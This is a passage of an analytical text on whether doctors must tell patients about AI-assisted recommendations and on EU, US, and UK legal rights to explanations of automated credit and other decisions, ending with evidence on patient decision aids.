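Unlike Maya, a patient can usually still refuse a recommendation. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate. The doctor explains the operation, its benefits and its risks, which include incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery over active surveillance, which means monitoring the tumour and treating it only if it gets worse. The system based its recommendation on his age, the size of the tumour and other details in his medical record.

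Active surveillance is a reasonable alternative to surgery, so the doctor should discuss it whether or not she used AI. The dispute is over whether she must also tell the patient that an AI contributed to her advice. Knowing this could affect how much he trusts the recommendation and whether he seeks a second opinion, though it would not add to the surgical risks he has to consider.

### How the three standards apply

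The answer depends on how much the AI influenced the doctor and on what she knows about the patient.

| Situation | Professional-practice standard | Reasonable-person standard | Particular-person standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was one of many influences | No duty | Probably no duty | No duty, unless she should know that he would care |
| The doctor follows the AI almost automatically | No duty, unless doctors customarily tell patients | Probably a duty | Probably a duty |
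| The patient has told her that he distrusts AI | No duty, unless doctors customarily tell patients | Probably no duty | Duty |

Cohen's impression is that few doctors tell patients about the computer aids they consult in the background. If so, the professional-practice standard protects the doctor in all three situations. For newer kinds of AI, there may be no custom about telling patients, as with lenders.

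Under the reasonable-person standard, the AI's influence matters more. Cohen guesses that patients would care a lot if the decision was important and the doctor simply adopted the AI's recommendation. That seems right, since the patient would be getting the AI's judgment while thinking it was the doctor's.

The standards differ most in the last row. Cohen imagines a patient whose brother died in an assembly-line accident involving AI, and who refuses to let an AI tell him how to treat his cancer. Cohen doubts that US law would help the patient, because the information must matter to a reasonable person. The patient would have a much better claim in Australia, where even an unreasonable fear counts if the doctor knows about it.

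### Why US courts would probably accept silence

Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles, the habits of colleagues they trained with and the results of their last 30 patients. Nobody expects them to list all this for patients. Cohen argues that if an AI recommendation is just one more influence, a doctor need not mention it under either of the informed consent standards that US states use.

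A patient's lawyer would therefore look for a closer comparison, such as *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983). In that case, a man had asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated instead. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that patients have a right to know who will operate. An AI that effectively makes the diagnosis seems a little like an undisclosed substitute surgeon, but less so if the doctor weighs its advice and decides for herself.

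In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. The doctor in that case had not told a patient that he planned to use the patient's spleen, once removed, to develop a cell line. The ruling could support a duty to tell patients about an AI if the hospital had adopted it to save money, but not if the hospital had adopted it to improve care.

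Cohen also considers doctors' experience. An AI can let a general practitioner do work that used to need a specialist, and a patient might want to know that his doctor could not have done it alone. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a surgeon's inexperience with a difficult aneurysm operation was material. But most US courts do not require doctors to volunteer such facts.

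Cohen concludes that US informed consent doctrine mostly does not require doctors to tell patients that they used AI. A patient has a better case if he asked about AI and the doctor misled him, if the AI effectively made the decision, if the AI was serving a goal that conflicted with his interests, or if the doctor had no good reason to believe that the AI worked. Cohen thinks that even these cases would be hard to win. Some states also limit informed consent claims to surgery and other invasive procedures, so a patient there would have no such claim if an AI recommended a drug.

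Proving causation would also be difficult. Suppose the operation leaves Cohen's patient incontinent. His doctor warned him of that risk, so he would have to argue that he accepted it only because he thought the recommendation was her own. He would then have to convince the court that he, or a prudent patient, would have chosen surveillance if told about the AI.

Legislatures can require more disclosure than courts do. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's medical record, to tell their patients. In January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act added a wider rule that providers who use AI in a health service or treatment must disclose this by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Neither duty depends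 on whether the AI's role was material, so in Texas Cohen's doctor would have to disclose the use of AI.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, would not help her patient. It requires a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

### What patients say they want

Doctors rarely discuss older decision aids with patients, such as software that reads heart tracings, even though these affect treatment. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) ask whether AI should be treated the same way, and argue that the duty to tell patients depends on the features of the particular tool. In surveys of US adults they cite, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to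 be notified. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.

These figures show that many people want to know, but not how many would refuse a treatment because an AI had recommended it. Someone can be uncomfortable with AI and still follow the doctor's advice.

Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, asked more detailed questions in an online experiment with 1,000 South Koreans aged 20 to 69. Each participant read five imaginary cases in which a doctor recommended a procedure to check for cancer. A radiologist had read the scan in one case, and an AI had read it in the other four. Participants then rated how important various facts were to their decision, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The table gives some average ratings for a needle biopsy of the thyroid, in the case where the AI was commonly used and performed about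 as well as an average radiologist.

| Information | AI read the scan | Radiologist read the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the procedure | 6.19 | 6.04 |
| Whether the doctor agreed with the AI or radiologist | 5.92 | 5.89 |
| The AI's performance or the radiologist's qualifications | 5.87 | 5.71 |
| Whether the doctor used an AI or consulted a radiologist | 5.66 | 5.38 |
| Whether a diagnosis without the AI or radiologist was possible | 5.55 | 5.22 |

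Park concludes that doctors should disclose the use of AI. One reason is that participants rated the use of AI about as highly as the procedure's short-term effects (5.68 in the radiologist case), which doctors regularly disclose. But participants also gave 5.38 to the involvement of a radiologist, which doctors don't have to specially mention. When people rate almost everything above 5, a high rating is weak evidence that a fact is material. The 0.28-point gap between AI and a radiologist is small, but it is better evidence that people see the two differently.

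Participants gave higher ratings to knowing how well the AI performed and whether the doctor agreed with it than to knowing that she had used it. They rated the chance to avoid the AI lowest. A notice containing only the words "we use AI" would therefore leave out what they most wanted to know.

People did not need significantly less information about an AI that was in common use or much better than an average radiologist, although Park had expected them to. Women, older people and people with higher incomes rated every piece of information about the AI as more important. Park therefore recommends adapting the explanation to the patient, much as the particular-person standard would.

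Patients also disagree in interviews. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study about stroke care, one participant wanted patients to be clearly informed and asked for consent, which they could withdraw. Another said, "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers."

There is less evidence about patients' choices. Cohen cites a 2017 report from the consulting firm PwC on a survey of more than 11,000 people in several countries. Respondents said whether they would let a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did better. For major surgery, 69% of respondents in Nigeria were willing, but only 27% in the UK. This suggests AI can change patients' choices even when it performs better, but replacing a surgeon is a much bigger step than advising one.

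*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* measured how features of an AI affected people's choices about the diagnosis of a rash. The study assumes that patients already know about the AI, so its results cannot show the effect of telling them. The paper also cautions that choices in an online survey may not match real behaviour. Cohen suggests testing the effect more directly by giving people the same recommendation with or without a mention of AI and comparing how many accept it.

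### Would a changed choice be enough?

Even a clear result from that experiment would not satisfy Hatherley, who denies that doctors have an ethical duty to disclose their use of AI for decision support. Findley and colleagues argue that information is likely to be material if it would change a substantial number of patients' decisions. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this would not oblige the doctor to disclose his sexuality.

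The example shows that a fact can change many patients' choices even though they aren't entitled to know it. They are entitled to know it only if it changes their choices for a reason that bears on the quality of care. The AI's role meets this condition more easily than a doctor's sexuality does, because how a doctor reached her advice can affect whether the advice is good.

Hatherley also discusses algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's judgment even when it is better than a human's. He says researchers have observed it in people who use algorithms themselves, but not in patients' attitudes to doctors who use them. The finding that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI is some evidence that the aversion extends to doctors, although people who are uncomfortable may still accept treatment.

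He adds that this aversion is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not act on it. That is true only if the AI does better for that patient. The argument also works only under the reasonable-person standard. Under the Australian rule, the patient whose brother died could have an irrational fear and still be entitled to an answer.

For the man with prostate cancer, the AI's priorities may matter more than the fact that it is an AI. Hatherley describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve quality of life. Such a system might recommend surgery to someone who would rather accept some extra danger from the tumour than risk impotence. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain such value judgments too, and that a doctor who knows the system's priorities can discuss them with the patient.

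His reply is partly right. The patient needs to know that the recommendation puts survival first, whether it came from software or a textbook. But a doctor who does not know what the system prioritises cannot tell him this. She should then at least say where the recommendation came from, so that he does not mistake the system's priorities for her view of what suits him.

### Warning patients about the risks of AI

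Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, bases the case for disclosure on the dangers of AI rather than on patients' preferences. Doctors already disclose risks that are serious and likely enough. Kiener thinks cyberattacks and bias can meet this test when a doctor relies on an opaque AI.

An attacker could make an AI diagnose cancer in healthy tissue by altering a few details of a scan in ways the human eye can't detect. Some US courts require doctors to disclose only risks that are inherent in a procedure, and Kiener argues that the risk of such an attack is inherent because the attack works without any fault in the software. Hatherley answers that the main threat from these attacks is insurance fraud, and that even simple detectors are very good at spotting them. He also notes that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which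 has shut down operating theatres. Hatherley's argument is stronger here, because Kiener's evidence that attacks are likely comes from cyberattacks on hospitals in general, most of which do not involve altered scans.

Hatherley and Kiener also disagree about bias. An AI trained on records in which doctors overlooked heart attacks in older women, for example, can fail to recommend tests for such women. Hatherley considers it a double standard to demand a warning about this when doctors don't disclose their own prejudices. Kiener replies that patients know doctors are fallible but tend to think of machines as free from human failings, so silence about an AI misleads them. The US surveys cast doubt on this, because they show that the public is already wary of medical AI. But a patient who is wary of medical AI in general still doesn't know whether a particular system works badly for people like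 him.

In his other reply, Kiener argues that a patient who validly consents takes on the risk of AI bias and gives up the right to complain about it, provided that the doctor met professional standards. Kiener considers this a reason to tell the patient, but Hatherley sees it as close to the main danger of disclosure. Hospitals and developers could use disclosure as a "buffer" against responsibility, by mentioning the AI on a consent form and then pointing to the patient's signature when the system fails.

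Hatherley would rather see an unreliable system fixed, given a very small role or not used at all. Hospitals can run a new system silently alongside their doctors before it affects anyone's care, audit it for bias and keep checking it afterwards. Patients can't do any of this, so telling them that a system is unreliable and asking them to accept it leaves the problem with the people least able to solve it.

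This is a strong objection to relying on disclosure alone, but not to disclosure itself. Surgeons who warn patients about infection must still sterilise their instruments. A law could require doctors to tell patients about AI advice and also state that giving notice does not relieve anyone of responsibility.

Not telling patients about an AI's advice can also protect the hospital. A patient who never learns that an AI advised his doctor may blame the doctor for a mistake that began with the software. If the hospital recorded the AI's recommendation in his notes and let him read them, he would have grounds for a challenge afterwards, even if nobody had told him about the AI before the operation.

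### Proven accuracy instead of an explanation

A hospital may have tested its AI carefully, yet nobody might be able to explain why it recommended surgery for a particular patient. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often lacks such explanations too. As Cohen reports the argument, doctors recommend treatments such as aspirin without being able to explain how they work, and confidence that a result is accurate can matter more than knowing how it was reached.

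Cohen imagines a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. She cannot explain why it would work and has no reason to believe that it does. A doctor who uses a well-tested AI also cannot explain why it works, but the tests give her reason to believe that it does. She need not have studied the tests herself, since she relies on a regulator's approval when she prescribes most drugs.

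This is a good argument in the case of the man with prostate cancer. If trials have shown that patients live longer and better when doctors follow the AI, he loses little by not having its reasoning explained. He would be worse off with a less accurate system that gave him a plausible story.

But an AI can be accurate for one use and dangerous for another. Kiener describes a system that predicted which pneumonia patients were most likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London defends that prediction as correct given standard practice, because patients with asthma usually receive aggressive treatment, which lowers their risk of dying. If doctors sent these patients home because of their low scores, however, the patients would lose the treatment that had kept their scores low. Kiener calls this kind of error a mismatch between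 the AI's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. A doctor who saw an explanation showing that asthma had lowered the predicted risk would know that something was wrong, which the system's overall accuracy would not reveal.

### A patient whose group was rare in the tests

Accuracy can also vary between groups. Suppose a system predicts whether a prostate tumour will spread, and its developers tested it on 1,000 patients. Only 20 of them shared the ethnicity of a patient named Samuel. The results below are invented.

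| | Patients | AI correct | AI's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's group | 20 | 14 | 70% | 85% |
| Everyone else | 980 | 902 | 92% | 85% |
| **All patients** | **1,000** | **916** | **91.6%** | **85%** |

The AI is clearly more accurate than the doctors overall. It would still have beaten them if it had been wrong about all 20 patients in Samuel's group, because its accuracy would have been 90.2%. Its overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how well it works for him.

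The 70% figure is also imprecise. With so few patients, the AI's true accuracy for Samuel's group could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so it might be far worse than the doctors or slightly better. London's argument supports using the system for most patients, but it doesn't cover Samuel, because nobody has shown that the AI is accurate for people like him.

Hatherley would keep the system away from Samuel's group until developers have tested it properly. Cohen worries that this could deny the group a useful system, since one that performs a little worse for them may still be better than the alternative. He suggests that doctors might disclose the problem and ask for consent, as they do when they offer a dying patient a drug that has worked only against a different cancer. In Samuel's case an ordinary doctor's judgment is available and may well be better, so Hatherley's caution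 seems right. If the doctor does use the system, she should tell him about the gap in the tests. A reasonable person in his position would want to know, and he could rationally prefer her judgment to the AI's.

Here, too, it makes sense to tie the duty to the features of the tool, as Mello and colleagues do. Samuel and a patient from the majority could see the same doctor and receive the same recommendation from the same software, but the warning matters much more to Samuel. The doctor can give the warning only if the developers have published results for each group and the hospital has passed them on.

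A general notice would not be enough. Cohen mocks forms that say the doctor consulted many inputs, including "supervised and unsupervised machine learning". *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a more useful disclosure that would take 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor would first say that an AI is assisting her and that a human remains responsible. She would then spend about 30 seconds explaining what the system is for, its main limits and any groups for whom it may work less well. Patients who wanted more detail could follow a link, and anyone could ask for a review by a human alone.

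For Samuel, the 30 seconds about the software's limits matter most. His doctor could tell him that the software recommends surgery and does well overall, but that there are hardly any results for patients like him. She could also tell him whether she would recommend surgery without the software's advice.

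## What laws on automated decisions require

Texas law requires doctors to disclose their use of AI whether or not it played a material role. Most laws on automated decisions similarly list what a company must tell people, rather than requiring it to disclose whatever would matter to them. The best known is the GDPR, and lawyers argued for years over whether it requires an explanation at all.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

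In 1978 France barred its courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, extends this idea to companies and public bodies across the EU.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

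Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they obtain a person's data and later if the person asks. That phrase could mean the reasons for the person's own result or only a general account of the system. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which can guide judges but creates no rights by itself.

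Sceptics could therefore argue that the drafters had left the right to an explanation out of the binding text. But the 2025 paper *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* finds the right implicit in Article 22, because people can hardly challenge a decision without an explanation. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski similarly describes the GDPR as creating "a version of algorithmic due process".

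Other scholars doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. One reason, given in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), is that the word "solely" in Article 22 leaves many decisions out. European data protection authorities tried to limit this problem in 2017 by advising that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if an employee approves every score without looking at the file, but not if the employee really considers each case.

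### SCHUFA and the companies that only supply a score

Many lenders buy their scores from credit agencies, which made it unclear who had to explain a refusal. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculated how likely people were to pay their debts and sold the results. The case note *OQ v Land Hessen* explains that SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans. SCHUFA could therefore say that it had made no decision, while a bank could say that its own staff had decided and that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

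The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. An agency whose score is used this way must provide the information the GDPR requires.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A phone company refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the years-long dispute that followed when she tried to find out why.

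CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more. It had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied.

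CK challenged the city's decision. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false as well as incomplete. The company had sent her a score that showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. This included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires, and what to do about trade secrets and other people's data.

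In February 2025, the judges settled the main argument about the GDPR by finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, covering both how the system works and the result it produced. They reasoned that the information is mainly meant to help people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The judges used Recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15, though the sceptics were right that a recital creates no rights by itself.

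### What the explanation must contain

Dun & Bradstreet had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data so that she could understand which of her data the company had used and how. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and the company could not withhold it on the grounds that the system was complex.

The word "actually" matters because of the misleading score. If the company had calculated one result for CK and another for the phone company, it had to explain the difference. A plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough, so the GDPR requires an explanation to be faithful to the calculation that was used.

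The judges did not require everything on the expert's list. They held that a company cannot satisfy the GDPR merely by sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Their reasoning seems right for a large model, but not for a scorecard as simple as Maya's.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, though they did not require one. They did not specify which changes the company must mention, so Maya's lender might try to tell her only about the 36% debt ratio. But it would also have to make clear which data it had used, and that should reveal that it had counted missed payments.

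Article 15 also entitles Maya to a copy of her data, which would help her even more. The judges pointed out that this is the right that lets people check whether their data are correct. She could therefore see both payment records and learn how the lender used them. These rights give her most of what she needs to contest the refusal, though she has no clear right to rerun the scorecard with the records removed.

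The GDPR helps Daniel less, since he accepts that his records are accurate. Górski objects that its wording is technical and focuses on the algorithm, neglecting the social setting of the decision. The lender would have to tell Daniel how it used his missed payments, but it is not clear that it would have to justify a rule that ignores his illness.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, because a regulator or court has to weigh the person's interests against the company's in each case. A company that wants to keep information secret must now show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person receives. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

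This is a sensible compromise. A lender can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret, and a judge who sees the formula can also check whether the lender's explanation is true. The weakness is that the process can be slow. CK won her first court ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the judges were still deciding what she should have received. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long. Rijo reports a faster result in May 2025, when an Austrian court applied the new ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

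### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, but it also gives individuals a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer of certain AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament added the right late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry.

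Article 86 applies to systems on one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment, the pricing of health and life insurance, and triage in emergency care. The list doesn't cover software that advises a doctor on ordinary treatment, so Cohen's patient with prostate cancer could not use Article 86 to learn about the AI behind his doctor's recommendation.

For loans, Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR because the decision only has to be made "on the basis of" the system's output. The word "predominantly" in the preamble narrows this somewhat. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the right covers any use of AI that is likely to influence the outcome substantially. If a loan officer takes a score seriously but makes up her own mind, her decision might therefore fall under Article 86 and not under the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner also acknowledge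 that the SCHUFA ruling had already removed much of the need for a separate right.

#### Did the start date move?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, moving the start date of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to December 2027 for the systems on this list. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

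One argument lenders have for ignoring Article 86 for now is that no system is officially high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III and do not apply until December 2027. This is debatable, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk systems.

The other, stronger argument rests on the amended Article 111, which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date, unless someone significantly changes the system's design after that date. By its plain wording, the exemption covers the whole Act, and "operators" include deployers. A lender that installs a scoring system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the preamble describes it as a grace period for the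 companies that supply these systems.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A borrower whose lender relies entirely on a score would probably use the GDPR instead.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

People refused credit in the EU now have a more specific right to an explanation under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through laws that each member state had to pass. The right covers any credit assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, as it sometimes could under Article 22 of the GDPR.

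The borrower can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks, according to the text on the legal website LawPlayer. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, writes that she can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the outcome.

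It is still unclear how much the explanation must contain. Górski thinks the GDPR is an important guide because its wording is similar, but adds that not everyone agrees. The directive may well require more than the GDPR, since the lender has to explain the whole assessment, including the logic of the automated processing.

Daniel could use this right to tell a member of staff that he was ill when he missed the payments and to ask for a review. Maya could do the same with her bank statements. But the directive does not guarantee that the reviewer will change the decision.

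### US refusal letters

US lenders must explain refusals whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving the application. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* explains that the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

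Regulation B includes a sample form on which the lender ticks its principal reasons. Two of the entries, "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", fit Maya's case well. A complex model might refuse someone for a reason that is not on the form, and a lender could be tempted to tick the closest entry. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against this and said that a complicated algorithm does not excuse vague reasons. The circulars only interpret Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons even if the bureau abandons its guidance.

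A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people find errors in their credit reports. If a lender rejects an applicant partly because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. It must also tell her that she can get a free copy by asking within 60 days and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

The second notice could be more useful to Maya than the list of reasons. She would receive it without asking, and it would direct her to the records she needs to check. But she would not learn from either notice that removing both missed payments would have got her the loan. Even if she corrected the records, the lender would not have to reopen her application, so she would probably have to apply again.

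### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it had taken effect. According to the law firm Finnegan, the new law, Senate Bill 189, drops the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. It focuses on what people are told about decisions and how they can respond. It applies when a system "materially influences" an important decision, so human review does not automatically exempt the decision.

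A deployer must give notice before it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the deployer must also provide a simple way to request more information, and explain her rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for human review. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that the reviewer must look at the relevant evidence and must not simply defer to the system.

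How useful this is will depend on rules that the state's attorney general, whose office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026, must adopt by 1 January 2027. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, objects to notices that name only a category of data. In an example from Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, an applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she is told that the employer counted four months of experience when it required twelve, she can check the record or question the requirement.

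Thornhill's point applies equally to loans. "Credit history" would not tell Maya what to look for, but "two missed payments" would.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue under it. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

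California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They cover systems that replace, or largely replace, human judgment in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A business must notify people before using such a system on them. If someone asks afterwards, the business must explain enough of the system's logic for her to understand how the system used her data to produce its output. This is close to the reasonable-person standard because it depends on what a consumer needs to understand the explanation.

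California's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of the information in a typical loan application. Borrowers will therefore benefit less than the rules suggest, and a refused tenant may get a fuller explanation than a refused borrower.

### The United Kingdom

Maya's lender works in pounds, so UK law would probably apply to her. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. As Rijo explains, companies may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. EU law, by contrast, generally restricts such decisions, with a few exceptions.

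Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires a company to give people information about an automated decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22C does not specify what the information must include, but Article 22D allows ministers to add detail through regulations.

Maya also keeps a right of access to her data and to information about the logic of the decision. UK judges may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling when they interpret that right, but they do not have to follow it. So she can be fairly confident of seeing her payment records, but less sure of learning whether they changed the result.

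A person affected by an AI's decision might not know to ask for an explanation. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 that people are often unaware that AI affects them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Who explains | When | What the person receives | Closest match |
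|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | The company that makes the decision, or a credit agency whose score largely determines it | When it obtains the data, and later on request | The data used, how the system used them and, on request, a copy of the data | Grounds for a challenge |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | On request, after the decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Grounds for a challenge |
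| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | The lender | On request | An explanation of the credit assessment, and a review | Grounds for a challenge |
| Regulation B (US) | The lender | Within 30 days of the application | Specific principal reasons, or how to get them | None, though nearest to the reasonable-person standard |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The lender, then the credit agency | After a refusal based on a credit report | The agency's name, and rights to a free report and to dispute errors | Grounds for a challenge |
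| California's rules | The business using the system | Before use, and later on request | How the system used the person's data | Reasonable-person standard |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 189 | The deployer | Before use, and within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | The decision, the system's role, and rights to correction and review | Grounds for a challenge |
| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | The company that makes the decision | After the decision | Information about the decision, and a way to contest it | Grounds for a challenge |

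Regulation B is the hardest to match to a disclosure standard. A lender does not have to tell an applicant how close she came to approval, though a reasonable applicant would want to know, so the rule does not follow the reasonable-person standard. It does not follow the professional-practice standard either, because a lender can't defend a vague letter by showing that its competitors send the same one.

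None of these laws adopts the particular-person standard. Article 86 comes closest, because the right to an explanation depends partly on whether the person thinks the decision harms her. But her belief does not change what the deployer must tell her. A lender that knew about Maya's doubts would owe her the same explanation it owes Daniel.

Some decisions fall largely outside these laws, and the choice of Samuel's treatment would be one of them if he lived in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely apply because his doctor makes the recommendation and he decides whether to accept it, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover ordinary treatment advice. He would have to rely on medical disclosure law to learn that the software had hardly been tested on people like him.

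## What disclosure changes in patients' choices

If Samuel's doctor warned him that the software had hardly been tested on people like him, he might choose differently or still follow her recommendation. Researchers have tested giving patients better information in more than 200 trials. The information covered the risks and benefits of treatments and tests, not a doctor's use of AI, but the trials show how often it changes what patients do.

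### What decision aids do

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains a medical choice, gives evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of these matter most to her. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, first reviewed these aids in 2003. The latest edition of the review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared people given an aid with people given usual care, which could mean general information or nothing at all.

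| Measure | What it records | Result with a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Score out of 100 on a test about the options | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate view of risk | Share of people who know roughly how likely the outcomes are | 1.94 times as large |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | Share who understand the options and choose one that suits what they care about | 1.75 times as large |
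| Feeling uninformed | Self-rating out of 100 | 10.0 points lower |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | Self-rating out of 100 | 7.9 points lower |
| Passive role | Share who leave the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as large |
| Regret | Self-rating after the decision | No difference |

The reviewers rated the evidence as moderately certain for the third row and highly certain for the rest.

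In the previous edition, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017), people under usual care had an average knowledge score of 57 out of 100, and about 29 in 100 made an informed choice that fitted their values. If that second figure still holds, a ratio of 1.75 would raise it to about 51 in 100.

This measure combines what patients know with whether their choices match their values. In most versions, a patient who picks the option that suits her but fails the knowledge test counts as a failure. An aid could therefore improve the result by teaching people facts, without changing any of their choices. Six trials in the 2017 edition measured only whether choices matched values, and they found no overall difference between the aids and usual care. The ratio of 1.75 is good evidence that patients understood more when they chose, but weaker evidence that they chose better.

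Appointments lasted only 1.5 minutes longer when doctors used an aid with the patient, and no longer than usual when the patient had used it beforehand. This partly answers the objection, raised in *Montgomery*, that appointments are too short to discuss every risk. But somebody has to prepare the aid first, which is easier for a common operation than for a rare one.

### Which choices changed

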